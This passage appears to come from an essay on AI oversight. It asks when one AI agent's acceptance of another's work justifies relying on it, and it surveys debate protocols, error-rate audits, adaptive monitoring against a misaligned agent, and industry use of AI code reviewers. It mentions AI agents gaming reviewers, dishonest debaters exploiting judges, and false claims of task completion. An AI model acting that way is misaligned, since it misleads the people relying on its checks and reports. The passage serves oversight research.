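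Later work has improved some parts of the argument more than others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) bears on the second claim, offering a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees for the same class of stable problems. The first claim remains the harder one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that oversight research should focus on what models can learn through training, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) says that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is an open challenge. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) argues that alignment safety cases in general need rethinking along the lines of established safety engineering.

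Even a complete version of Buhl and colleagues' argument would not show that the agents followed a step-by-step procedure. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument is about how often the system is wrong.

### From "accepted" to "may be used"

An ordinary two-agent check needs a much shorter argument, but the argument still has several steps. Each row of the table gives one step from "the second agent accepted" to "this result may be used".

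| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The stored verdict is the second agent's verdict on this chain | Raw outputs, with technical errors recorded separately from rejections |
| The second agent carried out its protocol on this chain | Records of required calls, and some reason to think it judged the steps that need no call |
| When it carries out the protocol, it seldom passes an invalid step on problems like this one | Seeded and natural errors, with valid chains to measure false rejections |
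| The chain answers the question asked, and the actions it reports took place | A separate reading of the question, and the first agent's tool records |
| The remaining risk of error is acceptable for this use | The cost of a wrong result, and how soon someone would notice it |

The second link is usually missing because logs don't cover steps that need no tool call, and a seeded-error test shows only how the agent treated other chains of reasoning.

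Operators fill this gap by assuming that the agent behaves in use as it did in testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a broader version of the problem, that the alignment of AI overseers "is itself unverified", and calls it a core research gap.

### Whether error rates are enough

One response is that the second link is unnecessary. A user wants to know how often accepted results are wrong, and an operator can measure that without knowing how the second agent works. Experts could examine a random sample of 300 results that the system accepted in real use. If they found no invalid chains, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the chains accepted in that period were invalid. This avoids the doubts about planted errors, because the sample comes from real work.

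Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, provide a stronger version that still works when conditions change. Several weak overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and the system compares their scores with those for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A number λ determines how heavily their concerns count. After each decision, the system updates it:

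λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm, η is the step size, and ℓₜ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it did not. Harm therefore makes the system more cautious, and harmless actions gradually relax it. Adding up the updates over T decisions gives:

average harm = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT)

A high enough λ makes the system choose the fallback every time, so λ can't keep rising and the last term shrinks toward zero. If α is 5%, η is 0.1 and λ ends at most 2 above its starting value, average harm is at most 7% after 1,000 decisions and 5.2% after 10,000. This holds even if an adversary picks the situations. In experiments on programming tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, the measured rates came close to the targets.

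The method needs a safe fallback, and someone has to observe the harm. For a two-agent check, the harm is an invalid chain of reasoning that the second agent accepted, and nobody notices it. Faulty software may later crash and reveal the fault, but a subtle error in a proof may stay hidden for years. An expert audit doesn't help if the experts can't judge the work. A long-run average also allows failures to cluster.

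Opponents argue that measured rates stop applying when conditions change. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the extreme example of a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the agent says. On a sample of grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often without checking anything. If a dishonest agent replaced Sonnet, the judge would believe its lies as well.

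They propose a different score, the judge's confidence in an agent that argues for the true answer compared with its confidence in one that argues for the false answer:

log p(true) − log p(false)

The credulous judge believes both agents completely and scores log 1 − log 1 = 0. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the truthful agent and 0.6 to the lying agent scores about 0.29. This score still measures behavior, so the example shows that some error rates are badly chosen, not that operators always need to know the procedure.

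Knowing the procedure matters more when an operator has to predict what will happen under untested conditions. An operator who knows that the second agent solves the problem again and compares answers can expect it to fail on problems it can't solve, which he couldn't infer from a 1% miss rate alone.

Error rates can therefore justify relying on a check when the work is repetitive, its faults are found, the agents stay the same, and a single failure is tolerable. But people often want a second agent for work that is new and difficult and whose faults may never be found, and error rates alone are weak grounds for relying on a check of that work.

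### What leading developers are known to use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that "there is no documented case" of leading AI developers using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols, such as debate, are meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Developers may use them without saying so, but outsiders have no public record to assess.

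Simpler forms of two-agent checking are in wide use. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that a model reviews every internal pull request, or proposed code change, at OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz also mentioned the risks that developers rely on the reviewer too much and that models learn to game it.

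ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a second-hand summary of OpenAI's account, reports that developers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms, even if it missed more faults, so that developers would keep trusting it. That is sensible for a tool that assists human reviewers, and OpenAI's documentation offers it to customers as "another high-signal review pass", but it is a poor choice if people treat the absence of comments as approval. The 52.7% covers only comments the reviewer made, so it does not measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

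Human reviewers may also be doing less of the checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a pseudonymous colleague of his who writes that there is little choice but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who says Anthropic has reached a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews are among the main safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. These are individuals' remarks and don't establish how either company checks its most important work.

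Developers have begun to measure whether agents report their own work truthfully. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its reports on the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviors it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. Buhl and colleagues list commitments that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 and 2025 to produce safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.
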